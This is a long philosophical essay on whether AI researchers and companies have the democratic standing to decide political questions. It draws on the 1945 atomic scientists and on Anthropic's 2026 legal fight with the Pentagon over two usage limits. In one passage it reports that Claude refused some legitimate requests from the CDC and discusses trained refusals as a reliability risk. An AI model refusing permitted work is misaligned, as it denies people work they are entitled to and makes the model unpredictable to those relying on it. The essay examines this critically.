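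The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". A contribution to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) argues that such responsibilities call for judgments that only people with the relevant expert knowledge can make. That is true of technical questions, such as whether a dyke will survive a storm, but not of how much the country should spend on raising it. A code that requires engineers to protect the public also doesn't authorize them to decide how much risk the public should accept.

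Dutch engineers faced almost the same situation. In 1934 they found that some sea dykes were probably too low, and five years later an engineer at the national public works agency supported the finding with models. Johan van Veen, who worked for the same agency, was convinced of the danger but could not say so publicly, so he campaigned to close off some of the estuaries on the ground that they were silting up. The agency and the responsible minister kept quiet about the risk, and newspapers were reluctant to print predictions of disaster. In 1953 a storm broke through the dykes, killing 1,835 people and forcing more than 72,000 from their homes.

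Nobody had asked Van Veen to decide how high the dykes should be, and the argument from standing gives him no right to decide it. But the argument doesn't support the secrecy either. The Dutch public could hardly authorize a level of risk that officials were hiding from it, so anyone who wants such decisions made through a public process has a strong reason to want engineers to speak.

### What researchers may do without a mandate

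One objection is that the argument applies to only one of the five forms of involvement, deciding for others. A researcher who builds an evaluation for a regulator helps an authorized body enforce its own rules. A researcher who informs a committee leaves the vote to its members. Advocacy needs no mandate, because every citizen of a democracy has the right to try to persuade others, as the atomic scientists did when they petitioned the American president in 1945.

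Engineers also need no mandate to refuse in ordinary cases. In 1990 Inez Austin, an engineer at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, refused on safety grounds to approve a plan to pump radioactive waste from an old tank into a newer one. She was withholding her own approval, not making a rule for the public. Her employer gave her the lowest rating of her 11 years there, and she lost her job in 1996 after a second dispute. Her treatment supports Florman's doubts about a system that relies on heroism, but it does not show that she overstepped her role.

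Refusing the interior minister is more complicated, since an engineer who does so because the minister lost the election has taken a view on who holds office. Defenders of the argument from standing can accept this, because the engineer can rely on the electoral commission and the courts, which have the authority to say who won. If they have ruled against the minister, the minister lacks standing too, and the argument supports refusing the orders.

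The defenders' best reply to the objection is that influencing a decision can amount to making it. If legislators cannot check what a researcher tells them, they may write the researcher's recommendation into law. A researcher who chooses the pass mark for a safety test may settle how much risk the country accepts, even if a regulator formally adopts it. This is a good reason for witnesses to keep their findings apart from their opinions, and for regulators to set the pass marks themselves. But it does not justify researchers staying silent, because legislators who hear from no independent researchers will still hear from the companies.

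### Political choices inside technical work

A second objection is that researchers cannot leave political matters alone, because their designs already settle some of them. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner finds some wisdom in the maxim that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. But he thinks that people who follow it too strictly stop looking at the devices. In one of his examples, researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The researchers' design helped drive out small farmers, whether or not they intended it to.

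Alignment research requires similar choices, such as which raters' judgments train the model and what the model does when nobody has given it a rule. If a team builds an assistant to serve any operator equally well, the assistant will also serve the minister.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel doubts that the technical problem is as independent of the choice of values as many researchers assume. They accept what he calls the "simple thesis", that they can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people want later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights, which rule out some acts however much good they would do. The choice of method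 may therefore limit which values a society can later choose. The worry seems less serious for today's language models, because companies can train them on written prohibitions, though the models still sometimes break them.

Defenders can reply that having political effects is different from claiming the right to settle political questions. Architects and farmers, for example, affect other people's lives without governing them. When a researcher has to pick a default, the respectful course is to make it easy to change, tell people about it and let an authorized body override it. Gabriel similarly recommends that the field aim for designs compatible with a wide range of values.

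This is a good answer, but accepting it means accepting that researchers can't ignore politics. Before they can hand a political choice over to the public, they have to recognise it as political, which takes some attention to the governance questions they hoped to leave to others. Winner's point therefore rules out strict abstention. It doesn't give researchers a mandate, and it makes the lack of one more troubling, because they are already making some of these choices.

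### The executives who decide instead

Critics also object that if researchers stand aside, the decisions will fall to company executives, who have no better mandate. In November 2025 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation. As CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* pointed out, Congress had at the time passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

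Executives have legal standing that their researchers lack, because company law and their contracts let them run the business. They may also represent shareholders, but shareholders want a return on their money, and that doesn't give executives a mandate to decide how a ministry may use AI. A researcher who declines to take part in such decisions out of respect for democracy may therefore leave them to an executive with no more democratic standing and a larger financial interest.

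The best reply is that Amodei's staff have no mandate either. If researchers took over the decision, one unelected group would replace another, and the new group might be harder to hold to account, since a parliament knows which executive to summon. Even Ben Green, a prominent critic of computer scientists who call their work apolitical, agrees that unelected experts should not govern. On this view the remedy is law, as Amodei said, and researchers can work towards it by informing and advocating.

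That reply is convincing about who should ultimately decide, but passing a law can take years and companies release new models every few months, so somebody has to set rules in the meantime. Researchers can reasonably help with that as employees if they treat the rules as temporary. An interim rule is easier to defend if the company publishes it, explains who wrote it and gives it up when a legislature acts. It also helps if the rule keeps later choices open. A company that refuses to supply a surveillance system for a year can still supply it later, but a ministry that already has the system will be reluctant to give it back.

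Calls for regulation can also be self-interested. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's warning about an AI-run cyberattack by accusing people of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He feared that frightened legislators would regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so both sides had a stake in the outcome. Rogelberg also reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns on AI safety and regulation. Every citizen's right to advocate justifies an engineer's letter to a newspaper much more easily than a donation of that size.

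### Fair procedures for choosing values

If neither researchers nor executives may settle which values an AI system follows, some other process has to. A 2026 forum essay, *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, argues that the raters who train models have no mandate to represent anyone and that companies can rewrite their models' constitutions whenever they like. The essay overstates its case in claiming that OpenAI's Model Spec had no outside participation, but its basic complaint stands because OpenAI has the final say over the public's comments.

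Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI, and that looking for the true moral theory is a mistake. Someone who found the true theory still could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about values. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree, and could lead to domination. The argument is close to Estlund's point about religion, and it applies to philosophers as much as to engineers.

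Gabriel examines three ways of finding fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people with different beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. Human rights are the most promising candidate, because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against violence, which have the widest support, leave many questions open, and rights to goods such as health care are more contested. Existing codes of AI ethics are a weak substitute. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness but disagreement about what they meant. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America were among the underrepresented regions.

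Gabriel also considers the principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. This raises a problem of standing because the choice is imaginary. Somebody has to work out what these people would want, and that person is likely to be an unelected expert.

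The remaining approach, social choice, combines people's actual views through voting or a similar method. This brings it closest to democratic standing, but Gabriel thinks the obstacles are formidable. People's preferences are not always good for them or fair to others.

Gabriel does not think that national governments can simply take over these decisions. A society's own principles of justice are a natural starting point, but Gabriel denies that controlling a territory is enough to give a government the right to settle how people use AI there. A government may be oppressive, and a system built in one country will often affect people in others. Holding office would therefore not be enough to give an interior minister the right to run a surveillance system.

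Institutions can combine these approaches. In 2016 Ireland set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. The forum essay proposes something similar for AI, and OpenAI tested participatory methods in its 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI. Researchers could testify before such an assembly and then build systems that follow its rules. But the Irish assembly had force because a parliament created it and the voters had the final say. An AI company that convened its own assembly could control the agenda and disregard the recommendations.

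## Two tests of the standing argument: the atomic scientists in 1945 and Anthropic in 2026

Under the argument from standing, researchers may advise and refuse, but they may not decide for others. But an adviser whom nobody can check may in practice decide a question, and so may a supplier whom nobody can replace. Two disputes over American military power test the distinction. In 1945, physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb advised the government on whether to drop it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, and the government blacklisted it.

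### Two reports in one week

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was five weeks from its first test. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists on the bomb's political consequences. One member, Leo Szilard, had been among the first to urge the government to start the work. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, opens with the scientists saying that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But they thought they had a duty to speak, because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

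They then argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Secrecy could not preserve America's lead, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science and could repeat the work within a few years. A bigger stock of bombs would not make the country safe, because atomic war heavily favours whoever strikes first. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, which required trust. If America secretly built the bomb and used it without warning, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon.

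The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It said America might still use the bomb against Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The committee also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race certain, America should delay the start of the race, because the first use of the bomb would show everyone else that it worked.

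Only part of this was physics. The committee made a good technical forecast that other nations would need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its technical forecast that a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years was poor, because the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. The claims about how Moscow and the American public would react were political judgments. The committee based its view of the American public partly on polls showing that most people opposed using poison gas, even to shorten the war.

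Franck's committee wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the arguments, and did not ask to settle the matter itself. It wrote that "the decision should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor changed the end of that sentence to "considerations, merely, of military tactics", so that it no longer questioned who should decide, only the grounds for the decision.

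Five days later, four of the project's most senior scientists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, came to a different conclusion. They made up the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee, Secretary of War Henry Stimson's group on atomic policy. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted to save American lives through immediate military use. The panel sided mostly with the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

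In the next paragraph of the report, the panel's four members wrote that, as scientists, they had "no proprietary rights" over the uses of atomic energy. They were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the subject, they said, but they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems it raised.

### What the disclaimer did

The panel let its recommendation stand after disclaiming competence in exactly the kind of problem it had addressed. A nuclear physicist had no special knowledge of whether a demonstration would end the war, which depended on how Japan's leaders responded to it, or of whether an alternative was "acceptable," which depended on how one weighed Japanese civilians against American soldiers.

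On a charitable reading, Stimson's committee had asked for an opinion, and the panel gave one and told the committee not to defer to it. This was honest, and better than claiming expertise the panel lacked. But readers can use such a warning only if they know how to discount the advice, and the panel gave no reasons for rejecting a demonstration. One possible reason was technical: the bomb might fail in front of the witnesses, and the panel's members could have estimated how likely that was. Another was that the Japanese cabinet might see a successful explosion and fight on anyway. The report does not separate the two, so its readers could not tell how much of the conclusion rested on the four members' knowledge of physics and how much on their judgment as well-informed citizens.

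At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan", including whether an invasion was inevitable. Saying so in the 1945 report would have been much more useful than a general statement about competence.

The panel probably did not change the outcome. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning on 1 June. The government also ignored much of the panel's other advice, which was to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and invite their suggestions. At Potsdam in July, President Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. So the panel's members did not make the decision, whatever they said about their competence. But their conclusion was useful to the people who did. Stimson quoted the panel's finding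 that there was no acceptable alternative when he defended the bombing in *Harper's Magazine* in 1947.

Both groups disclaimed authority and then gave opposite advice, so a disclaimer is a poor test of whether experts have overstepped. A better test is whether a reader could accept some steps of the argument and reject others. Franck and colleagues do better on this test because they set out their steps at length, and an official could accept the physics while rejecting the politics. But their report has a serious gap. When Compton forwarded it to Stimson, he pointed out that it said little about the lives that might be lost in a longer war.

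### Szilard's petition and Teller's reply

Szilard was not satisfied with a report that might never reach the president, so he wrote a petition. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, carried 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had rejected them, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities involved. A petition is a clear case of advocacy because it asks someone with authority to use that authority in a particular way. The army kept the petition moving slowly through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing.

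The signatories could not claim to speak for their profession. In July the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists on how America should use the bomb. About 15 per cent wanted the most militarily effective use. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. People on both sides could interpret "military demonstration" as they liked.

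Szilard also sought signatures at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller declined in a letter that made an early version of the modern argument from standing. He wrote that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a say in how the country used it. He thought the responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that the way to pass it to them was to make the facts known.

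Teller's principle was sound, but it did not justify how he applied it. The bomb was secret, so the people as a whole could not take responsibility for its first use. Someone who held Teller's view consistently would have pressed the government to disclose the weapon before using it, which was closer to Franck's proposal than to silence. Teller instead suggested that combat use might be the best way to inform the public. He thus gave an opinion on how to use the bomb in the same letter in which he denied that scientists should have a voice in the matter.

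In a 1962 book, Teller regretted the decision and gave a further reason for it. He said Oppenheimer had told him it was improper for scientists to use their prestige for political pronouncements. Oppenheimer had by then signed the Scientific Panel's report. Teller is not a neutral witness, because the two men had fallen out and he had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954. But if his account is right, Oppenheimer applied the rule to a junior colleague with doubts and not to himself. Any such rule risks silencing scientists who disagree with senior colleagues, while those colleagues go on advising through their official appointments.

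### Bridgman's case against special duties

After the war, many physicists came to believe that their work had given them special responsibilities. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the 1946 Nobel Prize, rejected this in his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*. He argued that scientists seldom apply their discoveries themselves and can seldom foresee how others will, and that society already has the means to control what people manufacture and use. In his view, a scientist who had to guarantee that every discovery did only good would spend half a lifetime forecasting and the other half lobbying in Washington, leaving no time for science.

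Bridgman's last point is about opportunity cost, but his deeper objection was to the unfairness. The public wanted scientists to take on the burden because they were able and understood the subject. Bridgman thought that ability did not create this obligation, and that scientists had only the same duties as other citizens. In his view, a society that assumes otherwise exploits its most capable members to avoid doing its own work.

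This is a persuasive objection to making scientists answer for every use of their work. It is weaker against the duty that Franck's committee claimed, which was to tell the government and eventually the public about a danger that almost nobody else knew about. Ordinary citizens have that duty too. Someone who sees a crack in a bridge should report it, even if the bridge is society's responsibility. Society could not control the bomb as Bridgman wanted until it knew the bomb existed.

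Bridgman accepted that scientists could care how their work was used. In 1939 he announced in the journal *Science* that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. He considered this a personal choice and did not demand that other physicists follow him. His position therefore allows scientists to withhold their work, as long as they are not obliged to.

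### The campaign for civilian control

Once the bomb was public, the scientists could address voters and Congress directly. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped to draft. It would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic energy agency and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Younger scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and other project sites travelled to Washington, formed a federation, testified, briefed members of Congress and wrote for newspapers. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi had at first supported the bill, so legislators could see that scientists disagreed about it.

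Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and after many changes it became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because Congress kept strict secrecy rules and gave the armed forces a formal way to influence the commission.

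Those defeats are good evidence that the scientists had not taken over the decision. They had more influence than most citizens, because the bomb had made them famous and legislators needed them to explain it. But opponents could answer them in public, elected representatives could amend the bill, and a later Congress could repeal it. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 went further and drew up rules for their own research. On the question of standing, the campaign of 1945 and 1946 is more reassuring than the secret advice of June 1945, even though it was far more openly political, because other people could check what the scientists said.

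### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did more than give advice. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and kills people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes the dispute in detail. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

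Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, it said that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The people who trained and tested the model are well placed to make that technical judgment. On surveillance, Anthropic had a technical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Whether the law protects citizens well enough is a political question on which building a language model gives nobody special authority.

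Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 he met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth also said that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems against sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

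Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to defence.

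### What the courts have decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She read the law on supply-chain risks as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

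Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue about the limits, but does not entitle it to keep the Pentagon as a customer on its own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with the company. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that published the article, had supported Anthropic in court.

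The government had already appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until a court in Washington ruled on a related case. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August decision too.

The Washington case concerned a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different supply-chain law. In April the federal appeals court there refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental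 black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that enforces its limits openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling on the other designation remained in force.

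On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different statutes, and neither result is final. Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, not whether the supplier was right to refuse.

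### The democratic objection

Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, developed the same argument by asking people to imagine a missile maker whose contract forbade the military to target innocent civilians. Almost everyone agrees with that rule, but somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian, who is innocent, and whether a death is a deliberate killing or collateral damage. American law and military policy have answers to these questions, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for them. If the missile maker may enforce its own answers, a clause that sounded harmless has given its executives some control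 over the country's military policy.

Luckey also pointed out that executives see little of the classified information commanders act on, and that giving them enough to judge each case would give them still more power. A president may also need to bluff, which won't work if the enemy expects the supplier to switch off the weapon. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in being the more agreeable supplier, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

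Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the objection further in a March 2026 essay, *Anthropic and Alignment*. Thompson started from Anthropic's own view of AI, citing Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is anything like that powerful, Thompson argued, then a private company that keeps the final say over its use is building a centre of power independent of the state, and no government will tolerate that for long. Thompson concluded that Anthropic should accept that Congress and the president make these decisions. Thompson shared some of the company's concern about surveillance and thought the remedy was a new law.

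Two claims are mixed together here. The first is a prediction that governments will crush private rivals, which may well be correct but does not show that they would be right to. The second is that a company should not have the last word on matters of life and death for a whole country. This raises Estlund's question of what makes someone boss, and Anthropic has no better answer than any other company. Even a perfect understanding of Claude would not give its engineers authority over American defence policy.

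### Refusing to sell and giving orders

Anthropic's defenders can accept all of this but deny that it applies. On their view, the army's authority over its own operations does not extend to its potential suppliers. An elected government can command its soldiers directly and its citizens through laws, but in February 2026 Hegseth was negotiating a contract. A baker who declines to supply a barracks has not taken control of the army's meals. The democratic argument would then establish who may decide what the military does, but not whether anyone in particular has to help.

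In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) disagreed with Lin on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration. But Thayer concedes part of this point, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping the business while reserving control over lawful military uses.

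That is a better objection than Hegseth's, because Anthropic wanted to go on supplying the Pentagon. Its strength depends on how much control Anthropic had. Unlike Luckey's missile maker, Anthropic had no switch, and its limits were terms in a contract. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once the military had installed it. If a commander had broken the terms, Anthropic could have complained, sued or declined to renew, but it could not have stopped the operation.

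The Pentagon's best evidence comes from Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them for permission when it needed to cross one of the two lines. Commanders can plan around a fixed rule that both sides know in advance, but a company that grants exceptions during an operation is taking part in it. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic weakened its position by offering to be flexible. Lin, however, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

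Restrictions trained into the model raise another difficulty. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Unlike a contract clause, which lawyers have to enforce, a trained refusal takes effect immediately, and nobody outside the company can easily predict it. The appeals court's majority had reason to treat such refusals as a matter of military reliability. Suppliers also have reason to put limits on government use into contracts, where the customer can read them before signing.

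### The missing statute

Much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out was lawful mainly because no legislature had considered it, so allowing "all lawful uses" would not have been deference to a democratic decision. When the dispute began, no federal statute specified how much human control a weapon must have. A Pentagon directive required appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon wrote that directive itself and can revise it. On surveillance, agencies could buy records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could assemble millions of such records into individual profiles.

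That weakens Luckey's contrast between elected leaders and company executives. The voters' representatives had not chosen to allow these uses. The word "lawful" needs as much interpretation as "civilian" does, and the Pentagon's lawyers would have interpreted the clause in private. But the president and his appointees ultimately answer to voters and Amodei does not, so when Congress is silent, the executive branch has a weak democratic claim and the company has none.

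This gives the company no right to fill the gap for everybody, but it can still decline to supply a use the legislature has never considered. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued along these lines in March 2026. They wrote that the leading companies' models perform about equally well, so the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. They did not regard Anthropic as a hero for refusing, and thought the country needed stronger democratic rules on military AI more than it needed companies with principles.

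Congress could also overrule a supplier. It could require AI companies to sell to the military without conditions, or forbid both uses that Anthropic objected to. Invoking the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, would have been more respectful of democracy than the designation he chose, because Congress passed that act to compel supply. It is doubtful that the act would have allowed him to remove a contract term, but a court could have decided that after hearing both sides.

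### When a supplier is hard to replace

The answer that the Pentagon can buy AI elsewhere works only while another supplier exists. One did in February, as Hegseth himself said, and Fortune notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the military and perhaps on what terms, but not whether the military would have AI.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was not so easy to replace. Both Trump and Hegseth allowed the government six months to phase out its products. In April, after the designation, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and offered it to government partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began to deploy it. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not believe the company was a saboteur. The deployments also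 suggest that officials had found nothing as good for some work.

If only one company could make a model capable of some military task, its refusal to sell would keep the military from performing that task for a time. In effect, the company would be making a decision about defence policy. Its refusal would still differ from an order, because the legislature could compel the company, fund a competitor or have the government build its own system. The longer those remedies would take relative to how soon the country needs the capability, the closer the refusal comes to a policy decision. A refusal in peacetime would have little effect if a rival could take over in six months, but a refusal by the only supplier in the first week of a war could decide the war's outcome.

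Timing also matters because a company that states its limits before the military depends on it lets the military plan around them. If the company adds limits later, or withdraws a system that soldiers are using, it exploits a dependence it helped to create. Anthropic behaved well on this point. Its two limits had been in its terms from the start, the Pentagon wanted to change those terms, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition.

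Suppliers can also become irreplaceable as a group. If every leading AI company insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have no alternative supplier, and the companies would jointly be setting military policy, even though each could truthfully say it was only declining to sell. An open agreement among competitors to refuse would need a much better public justification than one company's decision, and probably a law to back it.

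A supplier in this position keeps the right to refuse as it becomes harder to replace, but it takes on more obligations. It should keep its limits few and clear, publish them, give long notice of any change and obey a court or legislature that overrules it. Anthropic met most of these obligations in 2026. The last will be the hardest to meet if Congress ever passes a law requiring the company to permit the surveillance it objects to.

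### A company's refusal and a researcher's

Almost everything in the dispute depended on Anthropic's powers as a company. It had the legal standing to propose the two limits and could afford a long lawsuit, although it estimated that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. An individual researcher has no contract with the Pentagon and can withhold only their labour. Anthropic could have replaced an engineer who refused to work on the military version of Claude, and Amodei could have ignored an engineer who wanted to drop the limits.

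The worry about irreplaceable suppliers therefore seldom applies to researchers, and the ordinary freedom to refuse protects them better than it protects their employers. Researchers also cannot claim credit for a policy that executives chose, or use it as an excuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have understood that their position was separate from their employers'. They filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case "in their personal capacities", although OpenAI had taken the Pentagon's business. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Like Szilard's signatories, they addressed someone with the authority to decide.

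Researchers made a more specific contribution to the limit on autonomous weapons, because the claim that Claude was too unreliable rested on knowledge of how the model behaves. The Pentagon could check that claim, since it tests each new version before using it. If a later model passes those tests, the technical case for the limit disappears, and Anthropic will have to find another reason or give the limit up. No test could settle whether the government should be allowed to track millions of its own citizens. The people who trained Claude can describe what tracking it makes possible, but they have no more say than other citizens in whether to allow it.

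## Whether technical experts in politics are a danger in themselves

The argument from standing would apply even if engineers always made good decisions, but the argument from technocratic overreach is about the harm they might do by using technical knowledge to settle political questions. Some defenders of narrow research conclude that engineers serve the public best by staying out of politics.

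Suppose a parliament leaves the drafting of a law on police use of AI to six researchers from AI companies. They might misjudge how police forces behave, because they have never studied one. They might write their own view of how much surveillance a free country should accept into a technical standard, where few people would recognise it as a political choice. They might gain lasting power if every later government needed them to interpret the standard. Voters might come to see them as partisans and stop believing them when they warn that a system is unsafe. These harms call for different remedies, and the researchers could prevent only some of them by staying silent.

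### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. He holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Linus Pauling had both in chemistry. He won one Nobel Prize for his chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, in a campaign paid for by manufacturers of vitamin C tablets. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud.

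Medical researchers could at least test Pauling's claim. Many questions about AI policy are harder because they are what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is whether requiring a licence for large models would make a coup less likely. A machine-learning engineer may know whether a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but historians know more about why officers obey illegal orders, and lawyers know more about whether a court would enforce the licence.

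Trespassers can argue in their defence that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed, and expects the claim about skills to be among the most common. He cites a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Their knowledge carried over because the same principle applied at both depths. Nobody has shown a similar connection between debugging a neural network and predicting how a ministry will respond to a new law.

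This is a good reason for engineers to be modest, but not a reason to leave the subject to policy specialists. A lawyer who assumes that a model will obey its written rules is trespassing too. Hybridized questions need people from several fields to work together, and engineers can do plenty while following Ballantyne's advice. He thinks it can be fine to investigate a question outside one's competence, as long as one doesn't hold a confident opinion about it. Experts can also make conditional claims. An engineer might tell the parliament that a certain method will detect most misuse if the police keep honest logs, and leave others to judge whether the police will do so.

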